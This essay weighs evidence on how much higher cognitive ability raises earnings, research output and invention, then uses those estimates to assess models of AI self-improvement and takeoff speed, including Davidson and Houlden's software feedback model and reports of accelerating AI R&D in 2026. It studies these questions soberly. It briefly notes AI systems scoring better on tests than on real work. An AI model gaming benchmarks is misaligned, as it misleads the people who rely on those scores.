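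*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the scores of about 59,000 Swedish men on a compulsory test for military service with their average earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. Scores rose with earnings up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average score stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The researchers suggest that family advantages and early luck, rather than ability, decide who gets the best-paid jobs.

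The test could have produced the plateau. The Swedish scores run from 1 to 9 in steps of half an SD, and everyone more than 1.75 SDs above average, about 4% of people, gets a 9. A man at 1.8 SDs and a man at 3.5 get the same score, so ability could keep rising with income among top earners without the average scores fully showing it.

Finnish data allow a test of this explanation, because the Finnish military uses the same nine-point scale and also keeps more detailed scores. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, found that switching to the detailed scores made very little difference, and neither version showed a plateau. The average ability score was at about the 60th percentile for men at the 80th percentile of earnings, about the 68th for men at the 90th, and the 80th for the top 1%. The Finnish records also replace the highest wages with a single lower figure,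 which should have flattened the curve at the top, if anything. A coarse scale is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the Swedish result.

Terviö considered whether the two countries might draw the line between earnings and capital income differently, or whether future top earners in Sweden put less effort into the test, but he could not explain the difference. *Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) then added Norway, with more than 350,000 men from each country, and found the same pattern there as in Finland. Since only one of the three countries shows a plateau, it doesn't seem to be a general feature of labour markets.

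The top 1% of earners in Finland and Norway scored only about one SD higher in cognitive ability than men with median earnings. Someone one SD above average is more able than about 84% of people, which is well short of exceptional. The Nordic results therefore don't show that top earners are geniuses, although in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen links them to his view that the very top performers in virtually any field are extremely smart.

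Even a real plateau would not mean that extra ability stops raising earnings. Keuschnigg and colleagues measured how able people are at each level of pay, but a forecaster needs to know how much people earn at each level of ability, and the two patterns can differ. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 workers are exceptionally able, and one in ten of them reaches a top job, compared with one in a hundred of the rest. Exceptional ability makes a top job ten times as likely, yet only 100 of the 1,090 people in top jobs are exceptionally able, because there are so many more workers without exceptional ability.

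Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes simulations by Denrell and Liu with a similar result. When early success makes later success more likely, the most successful people can be less skilled on average than moderately successful ones. Very skilled people already succeed nearly every time, so luck can't help them much, but it can make moderately skilled people the most successful.

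Terviö also found that average earnings rank rose in almost a straight line between the 15th and 90th percentiles of ability, and slightly faster above that. In euros, earnings curved upwards more clearly, as they would with a constant β. With a β of 0.15 and an average income of €40,000, going from average ability to one SD above adds about €6,500, while going from two SDs to three adds about €8,700.

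In 2021 Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris tested whether the benefits of higher cognitive ability level off for many other outcomes in education, work, health and social life. They used four studies that had followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. Higher ability generally went with better outcomes, and they found almost no evidence of a level beyond which it stopped helping. A curve explained only about 0.1% more of the differences between people than a straight line did. However, only about 49 people in a sample of that size would be in the top 0.1% of ability, so it provides little evidence about the extreme upper tail.

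### Differences within the top 1%

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded in 1971, is the main source of evidence about that tail. An ordinary school test can't separate very able 13-year-olds, because they all get nearly everything right. Stanley gave them the SAT, a university admission test for people about four years older, and their scores varied widely.

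Researchers later divided more than 2,000 participants from the top 1% into quarters by their scores at 13. By their thirties or later, the top quarter had roughly two to five times the bottom quarter's odds of achievements such as a patent, a scientific publication or a very high income. That is a large advantage for a group only about 0.7 SDs ahead, assuming ability follows a bell curve.

People with even higher scores did better. In a follow-up of 320 participants who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000, about 44% earned doctorates. A separate study of 259 similarly able people found that 37% had doctorates and 9% had patents. These children took part in talent searches, and many had ambitious parents and teachers, so ability may not explain all of their success. Comparing quarters within the same programme reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

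In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé used a measure closer to research itself. They traced 4,711 contestants from the International Mathematical Olympiads held between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point on the 42-point exam was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations in later life. A ten-point difference, roughly one SD among contestants, corresponds to 29% more publications and 55% more citations.

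Agarwal and Gaulé compared Olympiad contestants just above and just below the score needed for a medal to test whether the medal itself improved later careers, regardless of ability. They found no sign that it did. Opportunity still mattered a great deal. Contestants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer publications than equally high scorers from rich countries.

### Inventors

Finland's military tests also show how invention depends on ability. Terviö cites a 2023 study by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who matched the scores to patent records. About 7% of the men with the highest score on the visuospatial test, which resembles an IQ test, became inventors, compared with fewer than 1% of men below the median. If these groups are about three SDs apart, a sevenfold difference gives a β of about 0.65.

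An earlier paper by the same group, *The Social Origins of Inventors* (2017), found that parental income mattered much less after accounting for parents' education and the man's own IQ. IQ still predicted invention among brothers close in age, so differences between families can't fully explain the relationship.

Getting a patent, however, means crossing a threshold, and small differences in ability can greatly change how many people cross a high one. Suppose a person must be 2.5 SDs above average on a combination of talent, effort and opportunity to invent something. About 0.6% of people meet that bar. In a group that averages only 0.3 SDs higher, 1.4% do, more than twice as many. The odds of rare achievements can therefore rise much faster with ability than average output does. This applies to the study of precocious children as well as to the Finnish inventors.

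### What skewed research output shows

A few scientists publish much more than the rest. In 1926 Alfred Lotka found that the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten. Ability scores follow a bell curve, so a very steep rise in output with ability could produce this skew, but other processes can produce it too.

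The physicist William Shockley suggested in 1957 that research output is the product of several factors, such as choosing a good problem, recognizing a useful result and finishing the paper. Someone who is 50% better on each of eight factors would then produce about 26 times as much (1.5⁸). How steeply output rises with ability depends on how many of the factors ability affects. If one standard deviation of ability improves a single factor by 5%, output rises by 5%, but if it improves all eight by 5%, output rises by 48%.

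Luck produces skew too. If the logarithm of researchers' output follows a bell curve with an SD of 1.2, the top 1% by output typically produce about 25 times as much as the median. If ability correlates with the logarithm of output at 0.2, close to the 0.19 that Strenze lists for research productivity in graduate school, then β is 0.24, and the top 1% are on average only about 0.5 SDs more able than the other researchers. That advantage alone would make them 14% more productive. Effort, luck, resources and everything else must account for the rest of the 25-fold difference. Even at a correlation of 0.4, their advantage in ability would make them only 67% more productive.

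The correlation of 0.19 comes from four studies with a total of 314 people, so it could be far from the true value. Still, the calculation shows that we can't infer β from skewed output alone. For a given correlation, though, a larger σ means a larger β, which is one reason β can be higher in research than in ordinary jobs, where workers' output varies less.

Evidence on scientific careers points to both luck and lasting differences between people. In 2016 Roberta Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between, which suggests luck. Some scientists also had higher impact throughout their careers. That difference could come from ability or from circumstances such as working in a good laboratory.

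Early success can also lead to more success. In 2018 Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt compared young Dutch scientists who had narrowly won or missed a grant. The winners received more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years, although reviewers had rated the two groups almost equally. If ability helps someone win the first grant, accumulated advantage will increase β for that person. Much of this gain is relative, because the money would otherwise have gone to a similar scientist.

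### Estimates of β

The table collects these results.

| Outcome | β | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.14 | Strenze's correlation, with σ at 0.7 |
| Income, United States | 0.08–0.19 | Zagorsky, for an income of $45,000 |
| Wages, 22 countries | 0.12–0.28 | Hanushek and colleagues |
| Output in ordinary jobs | 0.04–0.14 | Validities of 0.22 to 0.31 |
| Output of graduate researchers | about 0.2 | Strenze's correlation, with σ at 1.2 |
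| Mathematics publications | 0.26 | Agarwal and Gaulé, per SD among contestants |
| Mathematics citations | 0.44 | Agarwal and Gaulé, per SD among contestants |
| Becoming an inventor | about 0.65 or more | Aghion and colleagues |

A reasonable range for β is 0.1 to 0.3 for wages and 0.2 to 0.5 for output among people who already do research. If we also count the effect of ability on who becomes a researcher or inventor, β could be 0.6 or higher, though the threshold effect makes this figure hard to compare with the others.

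Range restriction probably makes the research figures too low. Graduate students and Olympiad contestants vary less in ability than the general population does, so one SD among them is a smaller difference in ability. If the SD among graduate students is two thirds of the population's, a β of 0.23 becomes about 0.34 per population SD. Selection into research also hides part of the effect, because a student with a modest test score may win a place through unusual persistence or creativity. Low scorers in graduate school therefore tend to have other strengths that raise their output. Errors in measuring ability also lower β, but only by about a tenth for a good test.

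Confounding works in the other direction, because children from richer families tend to have higher scores and better opportunities. Strenze found that ability usually still predicts success after researchers control for parents' education, job and income, though family background also has an effect of its own. He cites Ganzach's *A dynamic analysis of the effects of intelligence and socioeconomic background* (2011) as evidence that family background matters less as people get older. Sibling comparisons also support a causal effect, according to *More than general intelligence*, but they don't rule out every other cause, because siblings can still differ in health or personality.

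Education makes β harder to interpret. *The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle* (Falch and Sandgren, 2008) used tests taken at age ten, before people had made choices about schooling, and found that most of the return to ability came through education. *Evolving Returns to Personality* (Izadi and Tuhkuri, 2024) also links cognitive ability to more education and well-paid jobs. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Can intelligence predict income*, controlling for education cut the standardized effect of test scores on income from 0.51 to 0.27. The 0.51 figure is the better estimate of what ability adds to output if school teaches able people useful skills, but 0.27 is closer if a degree mainly helps them get ahead of other applicants.

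Employers and universities that select people by test score can also create part of the correlation. Strenze cites a study that found IQ and income were more closely related in US states where employers used more tests. Such selection still benefits society if it puts able people in jobs where they produce more. In Strenze's own comparison of countries, economies grew faster where intelligent people were more likely to hold complex jobs, but the effect was weak and he describes the data as far from ideal.

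Wages can also greatly understate what ability adds. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States kept about 2% of the value of their innovations and that most of the rest went to consumers. An inventor who earns 15% more than a colleague may therefore create extra value for others that far exceeds the difference in pay.

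## From the biological evidence to takeoff speed

If ten times the computing power makes an AI system several standard deviations (SDs) more able, and each SD makes a researcher much more productive, research output could grow faster than computing power does. We can estimate this with the formula that links scale to output:

Y = N^(αβ)

Here N is the amount of computation, Y is the output of one AI worker, and β is the rise in the natural logarithm of output for each SD of ability. A tenfold increase in N (one OOM) raises its natural logarithm by 2.3, so:

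α = (SDs per OOM)/2.3

### Combining the estimates

Greenblatt's calculation from brain size gives an α of 6 standard deviations per order of magnitude, while successive AI models have gained about 1 standard deviation per order of magnitude. Evidence on wages suggests that β is 0.1 to 0.3, and evidence on people who already do research suggests 0.2 to 0.5. The table gives the exponent αβ for each combination, with the effect of a tenfold increase in computation in brackets.

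| β | 1 SD per OOM | 6 SDs per OOM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (low for wages) | 0.04 (1.1 times the output) | 0.26 (1.8 times) |
| 0.2 (low for research) | 0.09 (1.2 times) | 0.52 (3.3 times) |
| 0.3 (high for wages) | 0.13 (1.3 times) | 0.78 (6 times) |
| 0.5 (high for research) | 0.22 (1.6 times) | 1.30 (20 times) |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that β, which comes from comparisons between people, stays the same far beyond the human range.

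The choice between 6 SDs and 1 SD per OOM matters most. At 1 SD, output would rise in proportion to computation only if each SD made a worker ten times as productive, and no estimate of β comes close. At 6 SDs, a 47% productivity gain per SD would be enough, and that is within the range of estimates for research.

The 6 SDs are also per OOM of brain size. The figure per OOM of training computation may be only 3 SDs, which would lower the highest exponent in the table from 1.30 to 0.65.

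Extra computation is still useful when the exponent is below 1. A developer can also use it to run more copies of a system, and ten times as many copies do ten times the work if they never duplicate effort.

### When progress sustains itself

Even an exponent above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff, because improvements to AI may become harder to find. If AI researchers become twice as productive but the next improvement takes three times as much work, progress slows.

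Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model this race between productivity and difficulty. They start when AI has replaced every human researcher at an AI company, and hold the company's computing power fixed. From then on, AI can improve only through better software, which includes algorithms and training data. They count software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies. If S is the level of software, its growth rate is:

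growth rate = constant × S^(λw − δ)

The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort, w is the weight of labour relative to computing power for experiments, and δ is how quickly improvements get harder to find. (Davidson and Houlden use other letters for w and δ.) Davidson and Houlden's central values are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.25. Each doubling of software then speeds up research by 23% through extra labour but slows it by 16% because improvements are harder to find, so growth becomes about 3.5% faster overall.

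Progress keeps accelerating only while λw is larger than δ, or equivalently while this ratio is above 1:

r = λw/δ

If r (which is unrelated to the correlation coefficient) is below 1, each doubling of software takes longer than the last. At the central values, r is 1.2.

The exponent αβ affects how many times software doubles when training becomes twice as efficient. The company can then train a more able model with the same computing power, which doubles each worker's output αβ times. The model also takes less computing power to run, which adds half a doubling in the number of copies. Davidson and Houlden put the total at 2 doublings, so their value for αβ is 1.5. They rely on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.2, and on studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.0.

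To estimate r from data, they begin with computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times whenever research effort doubled. Multiplying by 2 gives 2.8, and improvements made after training, such as better prompting, raise this to 4. They then lower it to 3 because computing power would no longer grow, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer collect easy gains at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen before AI takes over all the research. If we repeat these steps with other values of αβ, the result is roughly:

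r = 0.6·(αβ + 0.5)

For r to exceed 1, αβ must therefore be above about 1.2. In the table, only the combination of 6 SDs per OOM and a β of 0.5 meets this condition, and it gives an r of just 1.1. The other combinations give an r between 0.3 and 0.8.

Davidson and Houlden's value of 1.5 is higher than any in the table. At 1 SD per OOM, it implies that one more SD of ability makes a researcher 32 times as productive. The measured values of β may be too low for AI research, where Greenblatt thinks the best scientists at a company are far more productive than the median. But a factor of 32 is much larger than the factor of 1.65 that a β of 0.5 implies.

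They also estimate r without counting any gain in ability, and get 1 to 2. However, that estimate leaves out the last three reductions in their main calculation. Including them would lower it to between 0.3 and 0.6. Their case for accelerating progress therefore depends heavily on how much ability each unit of computation adds. They acknowledge great uncertainty, use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, and give about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

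An r below 1 could still allow a year of fast progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation would immediately make software progress about eight times as fast. With r at 0.7 and their other inputs at the central values, software would double 13 to 15 times in the first year, compared with four times in a normal year, even though each doubling would take longer than the one before. An r above 1 wouldn't last, because they assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. Starting from 1.2, with the limits 11 orders of magnitude away, r would drop below 1 after software had improved by about two orders of magnitude.

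### Experiments need computing power

A company with a million AI researchers and a fixed number of chips might not have enough chips to test all their ideas. In the model, labour can partly replace experiments. With w at 0.5, a hundred times as much labour makes research ten times as fast without any more chips, before allowing for duplicated effort. But if research needs labour and experiments in roughly fixed proportions, adding more of only one soon stops helping, and the software feedback loop could stall whatever the value of r.

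Past spending by four AI companies on staff and chips fits both views. Labour seems to replace computing power easily if we measure computing power in arithmetic operations, but hardly at all if we measure it by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, which may be the experiments that matter most. The result is also sensitive to w. Lowering w from a half to a third, with the other central values unchanged, reduces r from 1.2 to 0.8.

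There are good replies to this objection. Better algorithms reduce the computing power that experiments need, and able researchers can choose more informative experiments. In interviews for the *AI 2027* forecast, which Davidson and Houlden cite, AI researchers thought that having a tenth of the computing power would slow them by only 40%. But people who have never worked under such a limit may underestimate its effect.

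Experts also disagree about how much AI progress now speeds up when researchers work faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers five times as fast would double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it had observed. If the observed gain was fourfold, as in the paper's title, researchers would have to work 40 times as fast. The first estimate implies that the pace of progress rises with labour to the power of about 0.4, and the second implies a power of about 0.2.

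### Two forecasts of the first year

Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times, drawing each input from its range. They estimate about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

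Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute grows by six orders of magnitude in the first year after full automation, which he equates to about five years of ordinary progress. He imagines a company starting with 20,000 copies of an AI system, each working 50 times as fast as a person and about as good as the tenth-best human researcher in the field. After six orders of magnitude of growth, it has 20 million copies, each 200 times as fast as a person and about 6 standard deviations beyond the best humans. He gives roughly even odds that such systems could, within a year, develop technology as transformative as building objects atom by atom.

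In this scenario each copy gains 7.2 SDs, which would make it 4 to 37 times as productive if β is between 0.2 and 0.5. Having a thousand times as many copies, each working four times as fast, would multiply labour by 4,000, or by about 250 after allowing for duplicated effort at Davidson and Houlden's rate. Most of the extra output would therefore come from numbers and speed rather than greater ability.

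This calculation could greatly understate the value of ability if there are problems that no number of less able researchers could solve. It could also overstate that value if returns diminish sharply just beyond the human range, which Greenblatt himself thinks might happen even in fields where returns are steep within that range.

### What does not carry over from brains to machines

AI doesn't share the limits that food, childbirth and the length of childhood place on brains. Its developers face limits on chips, electricity and money instead, but they can raise these limits within years.

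A person also has only one lifetime to learn in. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a brain has about 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, at one a second. Under the "Chinchilla" scaling law, an artificial network with that many adjustable connections should get about 20 pieces of data for each one, or two million times as many in total as a person gets. If the law applied to brains, a smaller network trained on more data could match a brain's performance while using 4 to 5 OOMs less computation. But brains learn a great deal from little data, so they may follow a different law.

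Davidson and Houlden combine this with other possible improvements to estimate how much more efficient learning could become than it is in humans:

| Improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Enough data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
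| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Together these come to between 4 and 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden lower the top figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. They expect AI to be 2 to 6 OOMs less efficient than human learning when it first automates AI research, so the limits would then be 6 to 16 OOMs away.

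Most of these factors are guesses. The one for human variation rests on the assumption that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning adds about 30 IQ points, so it repeats the extrapolation from brain size to IQ. The largest gain in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden found in past research was about 2 OOMs in three years, for GPT-2-level models. However, that figure measures how much less computation developers need to reproduce an old level of performance, and there may be more room to improve what they can do with a fixed amount of computation.

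Copying is an even larger difference. Every human expert has to learn from the beginning, but a company can train one AI system and run many copies of it, each starting with everything the original learned. In Davidson and Houlden's example, a computing cluster that trains a system to expert level could then run the equivalent of a million experts. Copies would tend to share blind spots, though, so a million of them would probably be less useful than a million different experts.

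AI systems can also think faster than people. Fitting more neurons into a brain tends to lengthen its signal delays, so we can't infer from the evidence on brain size what the same brain would achieve at 30 times the speed. Faster thinking doesn't speed up every task, since a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast still has to wait for a training run to finish.

Finally, evolution selected for reproduction, while developers try to make AI useful. But they partly optimise for test scores, which can rise faster than usefulness. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) compare some AI systems to pupils whose teachers prepare them for one exam.

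### How people interpret the evidence

Yudkowsky expects a very fast takeoff. In his reading, hominin brains became much more capable without exponentially more evolutionary effort. He adds that people have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computing to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, as an AI could. But food that took less effort to obtain could also explain the fossil record. The reinvestment argument doesn't depend on fossils, but it shows only that a feedback loop is possible, not that r is above 1.

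Yudkowsky attributes a more gradual view to the economist Robin Hanson, while noting that Hanson hasn't confirmed the description. In this view, growth comes from billions of people making and sharing discoveries, so a single AI system adds little at first and growth speeds up as AI takes over more of the work. This fits the evidence that humans owe much of their lead over chimpanzees to shared knowledge. Even so, Hanson predicted in 1998 that growth would eventually be fast enough to double the world economy in somewhere between a month and a year. Yudkowsky's best reply is that past growth is a poor guide to what happens once workers can redesign their own minds.

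Christiano also expects a smoother rise, because he thinks the human jump reflects a change in what evolution selected for. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be far faster than any growth on record. He could be wrong if AI systems cross a threshold beyond which they can build on one another's discoveries.

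Jacob Cannell is more sceptical of a sudden takeoff. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell (2023) describes the human brain as a standard primate brain, somewhat enlarged and trained for longer. He attributes human success to a single transition, in which language let brains pool their knowledge, and thinks AI can't repeat it. He also argues that the brain is close to the best possible trade-off between speed, size and energy use. Evolution and AI researchers have arrived at similar designs, so he considers a sudden software improvement of many orders of magnitude unlikely.

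A commenter asks why Einstein was so much more productive than an average person if he had about the same computing power. Whatever made the difference, better software might do the same for AI. Cannell replies that fame exaggerates such differences and that human ability levels off at the top. The first point is fair, but studies of exceptionally able children and mathematicians have found that greater ability still goes with more achievement well into the top 1%. AI software has also improved by several orders of magnitude since Cannell wrote, but this took years, so his prediction about sudden improvements still stands.

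The AI researcher François Chollet questions whether a larger brain would achieve much by itself. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, and that people with extremely high IQs rarely have extraordinary influence. He adds that science already improves its own tools, yet advances at a steady pace despite exponential growth in resources. The first argument is weaker against systems that learn from human culture and use its tools. The argument about science is harder to answer, but whether it implies an r below 1 depends on how we measure scientific progress.

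The philosopher David Thorstad relies less on biology. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas become harder to find, that the slowest step limits the whole process, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance. But output can grow exponentially when ability grows linearly, and progress doesn't always slow when ideas become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping computer chips improving at their usual rate took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled just over four times, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. By that crude measure r was about 5, though chip makers also spent far more on equipment. Thorstad's point about the slowest step is harder to set aside because it is the same objection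 as the one about experiments.

### Progress in AI by late 2026

AI systems have recently gone from far below human performance to well above it on some tests within months. In March 2026, people could solve every environment in the interactive reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, while leading AI models scored under 1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9%, although the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the test's standard setup in November. The same page reports 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, where the best score in July 2025 was about 5%. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

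At Greenblatt's growth rate of 1.2 OOMs a year, effective compute grows by 0.6 OOMs in six months and 1.4 OOMs in 14 months. Both increases are much smaller than Davidson's four OOMs for AI to go from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, but he expected AI to master some tasks long before others.

AI systems' scores on tests of research skills have also risen quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that their success rate on a test of reproducing published results rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a comparison in which Claude chose the next step in a research project as well as or better than a human researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The comparison used difficult moments in real projects, where the human's choice may have been unusually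 poor.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's research and development AI already does. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of it fully autonomously. Leading a task means doing most of it from general instructions while a person supervises. Claude models made the ratings, so errors in how they judge their own work could bias the result. The figure doesn't measure how much faster research goes, and the tasks that AI leads may not be the ones that were holding progress back. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

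AI also does worse at ordinary professional work than its test scores suggest. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as making graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that the best models averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the best score had risen to 82%, but that no model met the standard on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. A single ability score, like the one in the formula for output, therefore leaves out much of what makes a system useful.

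The best evidence on acceleration comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to internal information. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

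We would expect a doubling of speed if AI were beginning to accelerate its own development, but the doubling doesn't show that r is above 1. AI companies' computing power was also growing, and people still directed the research. Davidson and Houlden's condition applies when computing power stays fixed and AI does all the work, which no company has yet tried. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that further progress may become harder to measure.
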